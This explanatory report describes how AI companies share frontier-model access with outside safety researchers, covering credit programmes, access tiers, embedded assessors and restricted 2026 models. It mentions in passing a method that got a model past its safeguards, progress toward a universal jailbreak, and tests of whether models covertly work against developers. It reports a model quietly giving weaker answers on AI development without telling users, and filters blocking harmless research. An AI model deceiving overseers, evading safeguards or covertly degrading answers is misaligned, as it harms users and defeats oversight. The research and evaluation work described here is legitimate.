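# How scarce access to frontier AI models is shared out among outside safety researchers

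## What is scarce, and three ways to share it out

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm, through accident, misuse or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Much of this work needs frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Private companies keep most of these models on their own servers, so outside researchers can do with them only what the companies permit. This permission is usually called model access.

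Ordinary customers buy basic access to frontier AI models. Some outside safety researchers also get free credits to pay for queries, unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards or, since the autumn of 2026, a place inside the company. There is not enough of any of these for everyone who wants them, so someone has to decide who gets them. At AI companies, staff have mostly made that decision. Other fields that ration research resources, such as astronomy and public computing, often leave it to fellow researchers or a formula.

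### Why outsiders need a company's models

Evaluators, who test models for dangers, are the most visible group of outsiders. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe four kinds of test they run. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or automate a cyberattack. A propensity test looks for a tendency to deceive or sabotage. Safeguard testing means trying to get round the model's refusals and filters, and human-uplift studies examine what a malicious person could do with the model's help. Companies run such tests too, and they see more of their own systems. But commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave them with blind spots, and an outside team may bring methods that the developer did not think of. (Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United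 Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, which is itself a developer.)

Other outsiders, many of them at universities, want general findings about how models work and how to make them safer. Some models are free to download, and a lot of safety research uses those. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined how well such models meet researchers' needs. They read 66 safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 AI researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and studied models through internal access in 26 of them. Of the 18 papers by academics, only one used internal access, while ten used downloadable models, five used a commercial interface and two used a mixture.

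Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project went ahead. Several wanted to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. One gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words, then continuing the conversation using x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the downloadable models of the day struggled, and there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model barely has. Those models are now old, and twelve interviews is a small sample. But whenever a behaviour first appears in the newest models, only people with access to those models can study it.

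### Studying a model and working with one

Researchers may want to study a model or use it as a tool for other work, and these uses call for different kinds of access. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, mostly discusses models as tools. A group that uses a model to write code or review documents wants the strongest model available, at a price that makes heavy use affordable, with few needless refusals. It has little need to inspect the model's internals. Nardo doubts that even retraining the model would help such a group much, since the company will already have tuned it for demanding work.

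Researchers who study the models themselves want other kinds of access. A reply to Nardo's post lists the ability to retrain the model, to inspect its internals and to write the start of its answer and let it continue. These researchers may also need an older model rather than the newest one. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees asked companies to keep old models available after releasing new ones, because otherwise nobody can repeat experiments on them.

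The distinction also changes how many people have a claim to access. A few capable teams may be enough to test one model for one danger, but every group that could work faster with a better tool has a case for getting it. Nardo's list of candidates includes evaluators, forecasters, grant-makers, academic laboratories and cyber-defence engineers. Nardo leaves open whether three to five organisations would capture most of the benefit or whether it declines gradually down the list. If it declines gradually, the company needs a method that can handle many applicants, rather than just a well-chosen short list.

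### The levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of what outsiders may receive. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, then combines them into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes what the one before it offers. In the table, fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on chosen examples. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients show how changes to its internal settings would change its performance. A classifier is a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs.

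| Level | What the researcher may do with the model | Information from the company | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send queries before release and read the answers and the written reasoning; query earlier training versions and helpful-only versions; switch classifiers on and off | Outline of the training topics, standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal test results, description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
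| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune on the researcher's own data; see the probability of each possible next word; change how the model picks words; see the classifiers' responses | Settings for tools and data access, detailed account of the company's test methods | 20 business days or more |
| AL3, white-box | Read and alter activations; see gradients; fine-tune towards a goal of the researcher's own design; inspect the classifiers directly | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

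Different kinds of research need different kinds of access. In Bucknall and Trager's sample, evaluation papers mostly needed ordinary queries, while almost three-quarters of the papers on alignment (making a model behave as its users want) involved fine-tuning. Interpretability papers, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, made the most use of access to those workings. Researchers also need information about the model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had never had that training.

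The access levels suit safeguard-reduced models poorly, because they reflect how much of its own technology a company exposes better than they reflect the harm a dishonest researcher could do. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, appears at AL1 because the researcher sees only its answers. Yet Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wanted help with a cyberattack could get it from such a model. One commenter on Nardo's post recalled that outsiders could once get the raw GPT-4 model, before its training as an assistant, with little more than a request, but that companies hold back helpful-only versions. This is only one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the risk that helpful-only models could be misused.

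In practice, outside evaluators have had less time than the 20 business days in the table. That figure comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign. Evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A short window therefore favours teams that have already built their tools, which is one way the terms of access narrow the field before anyone applies.

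### What limits the supply

Money is the most obvious limit. Every query uses computing capacity that the company could sell, and careful experiments need many queries. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that without free credits "it can get pretty expensive to run these experiments", especially to get statistically significant results.

Staff time can also run out. Company employees have to set up the special access, agree the terms, answer questions and supervise, and Charnock and colleagues note that those who know how to do this may have no time to spare. They suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, which would reduce negotiation but not supervision. Deeper access and longer visits both take more staff time.

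There is also the risk of leaks and misuse. Hurel and colleagues sort it into seven categories, from outright theft of a model to accounts that stay open after the work has ended. Researchers have even worked out details of a model's design from data as seemingly dull as the word probabilities it returns. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The standard example of a leak is Meta's LLaMA model, which the company distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and which was then posted in full on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had given out the model files themselves. Access through an API, which lets a researcher's program query a model on the company's servers, would not have exposed them in this way. The leak shows the danger of handing over the files at least as much as any fault in choosing the recipients.

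The law limits access too. Bucknall and Trager mention that companies may be unable to share training data for legal reasons. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal and technical safe harbour, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian report that relays The Washington Post. The products were already on sale, but permission to test them was scarce, and the researchers feared that a company would close their accounts or sue them if they tested its models without it.

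Money can ease some of these limits more than others. If a company does not give away enough credits, a charity can buy more. Nardo expects that philanthropic funders could cover even rising prices if companies sold access to their best models without a markup. A large purchase would still displace other uses, because computing capacity is finite in the short run. But funders cannot buy access to a model that is not for sale. That limit is partly the company's choice, since another user does not use the model up, though each one adds to the chance of a leak or misuse. The commenter on Nardo's post who listed what people need for studying models also guessed that the added risk could stay small if there were about one outsider with access for every five employees who have it. Nobody seems to have measured this.

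Places inside a company are the hardest to add. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted staff from four organisations as what it calls embedded assessors. Their access includes source code, training data and discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the team may talk to freely, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). More money would not quickly double the number of places, because each one takes up particular engineers' attention and needs an evaluator whom the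 company trusts with its secrets. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Three methods of choosing

Under managerial discretion, the staff of the organisation that owns the resource choose who gets it, without having to follow an outside ranking or formula. A landlord does this when she meets several applicants and lets the flat to the one she likes best. She may ask for references and have sensible reasons for her choice, but she is free to ignore anyone else's opinion.

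Under peer-review ranking, other researchers rank the proposals, and the resource goes to the highest-ranked. A film festival works in much the same way if a jury of film-makers ranks the entries and the organisers screen the top ten. Some observatories use distributed peer review, in which the applicants rank one another's proposals.

A weighting scheme is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns scores, shares or stated values into an allocation. Some councils let public housing in this way. They give so many points for overcrowding, so many for illness and so many for each year of waiting, and the next empty flat goes to the household with the highest total. In symbols, if applicant *i* scores *x* on each criterion *k*, and *w* is the weight of that criterion, the total is

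S_i = w_1·x_i1 + w_2·x_i2 + … + w_n·x_in

When the resource can be divided, the rule can share it in proportion to the applicants' totals, so that applicant *i* receives the fraction S_i / (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_m), where *m* is the number of applicants. If a company has $100,000 in credits and three applicants with totals of 5, 3 and 2, they receive $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. A single place inside the company can't be divided, so the rule must give it to the applicant with the highest total, and a small difference in the weights can decide who that is.

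Real arrangements mix these methods. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh the costs and benefits of each request, with the most sensitive access going only to the most trusted researchers. This could still amount to discretion, depending on who appoints the board and whether the company has to follow its decisions. They noted that tiers of trust raise hard questions about who belongs in each tier, what counts as research and what makes the decision fair, but they did not try to answer them.

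### Three pressures on the choice

The usual measure of scarcity is oversubscription, the amount requested divided by the amount available. Forty requests for four equal places give a ratio of ten. When the ratio is near one, a company needs to do little more than check that each applicant is competent and safe. When it is ten, any method will turn away good proposals, and there may be very little reason to prefer the fourth-ranked proposal to the fifth. People also spend more time writing and reading proposals, most of which are unsuccessful.

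Confidentiality causes the most difficulty for peer review, because reviewers have to know what they are allocating. If that is an unreleased model, telling them about it reveals part of the secret. The identities of the recipients can also be secret. In the discussion under Nardo's post, people with knowledge of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said that what it could disclose about its own access would depend on its agreement with the company. One participant gave two reasons for keeping access secret: known access attracts hackers, and it prompts other groups to demand the same. Others thought this far too considerate of the companies, which can easily refuse such demands. The objectors have a point, because outsiders cannot judge whether a selection was fair without knowing who was selected.

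A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome held by someone who selects or evaluates, and it can arise under every method. When a company allocates access, its staff choose the people who will examine their employer. Peer reviewers may be rivals or friends of the applicants, and whoever sets the weights in a formula can favour one kind of applicant without naming anybody. An evaluator can also have more than one stake. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. Anthropic would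 not pay these evaluators, but it would still decide which ones to let in.

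## Free credits and early access: application programmes run by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a standing programme that gives successful applicants about $1,000 in API credits. Outside researchers apply through a web form and do not need to know anyone at the company. Company staff choose the recipients at their discretion.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI accepts applications from people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and from nonprofits that do research, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must be based in a country where the company offers its API. OpenAI says it especially wants to help researchers with little money or institutional support.

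Applicants open an account with SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside service that handles the forms. In OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, they then describe their research question and how they plan to use the company's products. An older form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, called for more detail: a brief research design, a timeline, a budget, the number of people who needed access and any past work the reviewers should read.

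An award provides up to $1,000 in credits, which last 12 months and work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models. Staff review applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who applies just after the March review may therefore wait more than four months for them.

The reviewers check that the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and that the applicant and institution are genuine. OpenAI does not mention outside reviewers, scores or weights. It emails applicants after the review but does not promise to explain its decisions. The only appeals it describes are for researchers whose accounts it has warned or suspended.

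OpenAI's grants portal lists the programme's priorities as alignment, interpretability, robustness and misuse, but also fairness and the effects of AI on society. The page that leads to the application form omits interpretability and robustness, and adds economics and interface design. Safety researchers therefore also compete with applicants who work well outside safety. Arts Incubator's *Apply for the OpenAI Researcher Access Program* reports that the programme accepted an arts organisation in May 2024, and *Bloom* (2025), a Stanford study of using language models to help people change their habits, acknowledges credits from it.

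In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Researcher Access Program application*, a researcher says they won $5,000 in credits in August 2024 but could not get the credits or a reply from a person. That November OpenAI paused applications to update its systems, according to a notice copied into another forum thread, *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply*. It reopened the programme in February 2025, so earlier complaints may not describe how it runs now.

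### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's programme is only for research on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Applicants must be in a country where Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is available. The page does not list a university post among the requirements, and the form asks about the team and the research topic. Under an earlier procedure, set out in Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, applicants gave their institution, role and professional profiles, links to their most relevant work, and two or three sentences about their plan. Because the plan was so short, reviewers must have relied heavily on the applicant's record.

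Anthropic staff evaluate applications on the first Monday of each month. The usual award is $1,000, with more in rare cases. Anthropic does not write to the people it turns down, so an applicant who hears nothing after the review has been rejected. It reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason, gives no explanations and describes no appeals process, though people can apply again after some time. It previously promised to reply within a few business days. It now receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a single week.

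The award does not exempt anyone from Anthropic's usage policy. This is a problem for researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, because their work looks like the abuse the policy forbids. Anthropic directs them to a separate programme that rewards people for finding jailbreaks. The company can also grant exemptions to close collaborators of its employees, but the employee has to start the approval process, so a contact at Anthropic can help these researchers more than a successful application.

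Neither company appears to publish an acceptance rate. Anthropic's figure of "thousands" is the only indication of demand, and the company does not say how many awards it has made.

### AI for Science: criteria without weights

Anthropic describes its selection more fully for AI for Science, a separate programme with larger awards that began with a focus on biology. In its help page for the programme, Anthropic (2026) offers up to $20,000 in credits over six months and gives four criteria:

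- scientific merit, which covers the team's credentials in its subject and in AI, and its attachment to a research institution
- potential impact
- technical feasibility, meaning how much Claude would help with the work
- biosecurity, to make sure that the research could not enable harm.

When it launched the programme, Anthropic said its own team, including subject-matter experts, would review applications. This resembles peer review, but the company chooses the experts and does not have to follow their advice.

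In its official rules, updated on August 25, 2026, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" and says that the highest-scoring eligible applications will receive credits. The rules do not include a scale, weights or a pass mark, so applicants cannot tell how much each criterion counts. Suppose one applicant scores 5 for merit, 3 for impact and 2 for feasibility, and another scores 3, 3 and 5. With equal weights the second wins by 11 points to 10, but if merit counts double, the first wins by 15 to 14. Even knowing the weights might not help applicants much, because Anthropic reserves the choice to its "sole discretion" and makes its decisions final.

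According to the March 2026 help page, Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month. The August rules contain no review dates, only deadlines for winners, who have five business days to answer Anthropic's message. Anthropic also ran a special round last summer. DIGIT, a news site, reported that the company would support up to 50 projects with up to $30,000 each, or at most $1.5 million in total. Applications closed on July 15, and Anthropic was to announce the winners by July 31.

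To guard against favouritism, the rules exclude Anthropic's employees, their immediate families and members of their households. Anthropic publishes no comparable rule for its safety credits. In *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Anthropic claims to have backed "hundreds of projects" through the science awards, but it does not say how many applied.

### What $1,000 buys

Companies charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Prices differ between models and change often, so the sums below assume a round $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. These are not quotations from either company's price list. A study by Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, gives a realistic size for a safety project: 10,080 prompts. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each answer 1,000, then:

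- cost of one prompt and answer = 200 × $5/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.026
- cost of the study = 10,080 × $0.026 ≈ $262
- studies per award = $1,000 / $262 ≈ 3.8

The award would pay for the study almost four times over, not counting the cost of using other models to write the prompts and grade the answers. But if the model reasons at length and writes 10,000 tokens per prompt, the study would cost about $2,530, and the award would cover only 40% of it. Research on agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, is more expensive. An attempt in which the agent reads two million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $11.25, so $1,000 pays for 88 attempts, enough for a pilot study but not for a comparison of many models under many conditions. If prices were twice those assumed here, the award would buy half as much.

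For many projects, $1,000 in credits is useful but not decisive. It matters most to students and people without grants. Teams with other funding may use credits for only part of their work. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a safety paper from Geodesic Research, acknowledges OpenAI and Anthropic for credits used to generate data and grade results. The computing cluster came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

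Rejected applicants can buy the same queries, as Anthropic points out to them. Credits are still scarce because the company sets a budget, and awards for 2,000 applicants a month would be worth $2 million at list prices. But a refusal costs the researcher at most about $1,000. Refusal is much more serious when the researcher needs something that is not for sale, such as an unreleased model or an exemption from the usage policy. Neither programme offers these. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

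### OpenAI's call for early testers

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced two models, o3 and o3-mini, and invited safety researchers to apply to test them before release. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI suggested that applicants build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. It described the scheme as an addition to its formal testing, which already involved outside organisations and the British and American government institutes.

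Applications closed on January 10, 2025, three weeks after the call, with the holidays in between. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3 mini*, OpenAI asked applicants for their research focus, experience, published papers and code, and for which model they wanted and how they would use it. OpenAI reviewed applications as they came in and could select people immediately.

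OpenAI's short *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited use to safety research and barred testers from sharing their access, trying to extract the company's technology or training other models on the outputs. OpenAI could review testers' prompts and withdraw features without notice. Testers did not have to give feedback, but OpenAI could use any they gave. These terms applied on top of OpenAI's ordinary business terms and added no ban on publishing results.

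OpenAI does not seem to have published a list of the people it chose, or the number who applied. One team, Arrieta and colleagues from Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain, identified itself by publishing its results. They already had a tool, ASTRAL, which writes harmful requests on 14 subjects in various styles and uses a language model to judge the answers. They ran tests from January 21 to January 29. After checking the suspicious answers by hand, they confirmed that 87 of the 10,080 answers were unsafe.

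OpenAI had approved Arrieta and colleagues to look for unsafe behaviour in an unreleased model but had not exempted them from its API's policy filter. They discovered only during the work that the filter rejected 4,491 of their prompts, about 45%, as policy violations, apparently before the prompts reached the model. Because they could not switch the filter off, they tested the whole system and learned less about the model itself. They did not know whether the filter would remain after release, and recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked prompts if the filter was removed.

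The call was unusual because anyone could apply. In other known cases, a few named people received special access. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a survey of what companies had done for outsiders, lists two examples from OpenAI: it shared GPT-4 with a few safety researchers before release and let several academics fine-tune it in 2023. The survey lists no deep access at Anthropic except for someone called Ryan. This was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, whom Anthropic had given employee-level access, according to a 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute.

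### How other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on three kinds of support for outside safety research, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. MATS, which appears in the table, is a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

| Company | Mentoring | Money or credits | Deep access to models |
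|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own fellowship of four months; MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits | A very limited number of testing partnerships |
| OpenAI | MATS | Up to $1,000 in credits; $7.5 million to a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute | Independent assessors whom it trusts |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | A fund of $5–15 million a year | Possible for recipients of the fund, by agreement |
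| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators before the release of Muse Spark |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found | Anyone can download their open models |

The Google DeepMind entry needs some caution, because the Institute's link for the fund leads to an outside directory of grants rather than to the company. If the entry is right, Google DeepMind links money to deep access, which OpenAI and Anthropic's credit programmes do not. The four companies in the last row don't have to choose who gets access to their open models, because anyone can use them, but this also means they cannot keep dangerous users out.

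The size of the credit awards has hardly changed. The Institute's 2025 comparison also listed $1,000 at both companies. OpenAI has since started a fellowship for outside safety researchers, with a stipend, computing support and mentoring from its staff. Even the fellows will not have access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. OpenAI requires letters of reference, which at least bring other researchers' views into the selection.

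Both companies give access much more freely when they want scientists to use their products. Anthropic is offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding support for scientists*). OpenAI plans to give ChatGPT to 10,000 academics at first and 90,000 more over time, according to SiliconANGLE. At this scale, a company can mostly check whether applicants qualify and has less need to compare their proposals.

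### Is discretion good enough here?

The companies' best argument for keeping the process simple is the staff time a more elaborate one would take. Suppose that 2,000 people apply in a month, the company awards 100 of them $1,000 each in credits, and three researchers each spend half an hour on every proposal. The reviews would take 3,000 hours, or 30 hours per award. Spending a total of five minutes on each application would take about 167 hours. Giving every applicant reasons for the decision would take more time, and might help fraudulent applicants improve their next attempt.

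Letting companies choose applicants at their own discretion can also be fast, although OpenAI's quarterly reviews are not. The Spanish team was testing o3-mini 32 days after OpenAI announced the call, and a panel of outside reviewers could hardly have met in that time without delaying the tests or the release. The companies are also paying, so it is reasonable for them to support work they think is valuable. Their staff know which problems the companies are already working on and may be able to spot a proposal that fills a gap.

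Critics object that the same freedom lets companies decide what outsiders study. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues complained that access programmes often did not tell researchers they had been rejected. They argued that researchers had to wait for unresponsive programmes or risk breaking company rules, and that this amounted to gatekeeping, intended or not. OpenAI now promises applicants an email. Anthropic still sends nothing to those it rejects, but applicants know how long to wait before assuming they were unsuccessful.

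There is no public evidence that either company rejects applicants whose results might embarrass it, but outsiders could not detect this if it happened. They can find some recipients through the acknowledgements in papers, which leave out anyone who never published, but they cannot see the rejected proposals.

The programmes also publish little about what happens after an award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compares the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, including the three credit programmes described here and the US national AI research pilot, through which companies also give credits. Nine stated who could apply, but seven, including all three company credit programmes, reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda used AI models to code the terms and has access through one of the programmes, but the absence of published figures is easy to check. She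 also describes a free workspace with 25 places that her university had not cleared for use 18 days after she asked. This is a single case, but a company would still have counted the workspace as access given.

The case for staff discretion seems strong for awards of $1,000, because careful review could cost more than the credits are worth and a rejected researcher can often pay for their own. It is weaker for AI for Science, where an award can be 20 or 30 times larger and the company already claims to score applications. It is weakest for unreleased models, because researchers cannot get access elsewhere and the same staff who control it may be choosing people who will find fault with their product. Speed and secrecy are still reasons for discretion there, but the cost of reviewing thousands of small requests is not.

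Companies could answer part of the criticism, while still choosing the recipients themselves, by publishing the number of applications and awards in each round by topic. This would take little work and would not reveal anyone's proposal. The figures would show which subjects the staff favour, but not whether they chose the best work within each subject. To check that, someone outside the company would have to read the rejected proposals as well as the accepted ones. Some critics would go further and have outsiders choose the recipients.

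## Mythos and Fable: who was let in to restricted models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company did not plan to sell it to the public. About 50 organisations got access at first, and about 200 had it by June. That month the US government briefly cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's next models, and in September Anthropic released another model without first letting the British government's testers try it. Few safety research groups seem to have got access, and some that used the public version found that its filters blocked their work.

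### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also joined. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

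Anthropic also promised participants up to $100 million in credits. The full amount, split evenly among the first 50 organisations, would be about $2 million each, or 2,000 times the usual award in Anthropic's programme for outside safety researchers.

On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

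Good security was therefore necessary but not sufficient for a place. Companies presumably trusted METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to keep secrets, since both already handled unreleased models for testing. But an attack on an evaluator's code would not cause a power cut. A small safety group with excellent security would still have had no claim to a place.

This surprised people who had thought about the problem, including one researcher who wanted outsiders to have better access and had expected security to be the main obstacle. Senior employees at AI companies had recommended that outside groups work on security, but spending money on it would not have got a group into Glasswing.

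In practice, Anthropic chose organisations by managerial discretion, though its stated criterion, the number of people an attack could harm, looks a little like a weighting scheme with a single weight. Anthropic made the estimates itself and published no ranking. It declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, as relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

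Partners were to repair their own software, so it made sense to start with those whose software mattered most. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, which means that at most one in a thousand had been given access. It named "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansion, but did not say who would count as one.

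### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and Fable notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an extreme example in which the question "What is protein?" triggered the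 switch, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards.

Another restriction covered requests for help with developing frontier language models. At first, the model would still respond, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the technical document released with the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected so strongly that the company made the restriction visible the next day.

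Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its terms. Critics suspected that it also wanted to hold back competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the nonprofit Fast.ai, proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier development and everyone else would have access. That would slow the leader but help every competitor catch up, so it is doubtful that it would slow the whole field.

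Anthropic's averages cover all its customers, so they reveal little about safety research. A group that trains small models to study how deception arises could trigger the filter on AI development every day, while someone who uses Fable to draft contracts may never trigger it. The two together might still account for a tiny share of traffic.

### The government's veto

On June 2, a week before Fable's release, a US executive order asked companies to show the government certain new models up to 30 days before releasing them. The scheme was voluntary, and a classified threshold determined which models it covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see the criteria.

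On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

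The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the flaws were minor and that models already on sale could find them too. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

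The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took the government's worry more seriously. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, and if users could easily get round Fable's safeguards, they would have something close to it. But nobody had found a method that unlocked Fable's dangerous abilities broadly. Anthropic later tested the Amazon method and concluded that it exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

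The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would also block harmless coding and debugging more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos 5 was still limited to selected US organisations when Fable returned. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for the rest.

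Meeting the Glasswing criterion was not enough for those partners to keep their access. A power company abroad could serve 100 million people, have excellent security, and still lose access overnight because of its location.

### Britain's testers are left out

In a brief test of Fable's safeguards before the model's June release, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic reported that no other outside group had got as far.

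When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. American bodies had received access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model.

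Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share models due out on September 22 with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so testing second does not always prevent AISI from testing a model before it comes out. But if a company releases a model soon after the American tests finish, AISI may not have time to test it first.

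AISI had the expertise, a record with the company and a government behind it. If the reports are right, nationality counted for more than any of these. Since a better proposal cannot change an applicant's nationality, it is hard to see what AISI could have done to earn a place.

### Blocked safety work

Researchers at several safety organisations described their experience in an online discussion in the weeks after Fable's release. A researcher at Redwood Research wrote that cybersecurity filters had become a huge problem for Redwood's work on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The filters also affected work with Opus 4.8, but Fable's blocked a wider range of tasks.

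A METR employee said that if METR always had to work under Fable's safeguards, its ability to measure how well models do AI research would be badly hurt. METR had not said publicly what access it had to Fable. Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without the strict filters on AI development. A researcher at Forethought, which works on strategy for advanced AI, had requests blocked fairly often in about five days of use, though the work was reviewing documents and thinking through arguments.

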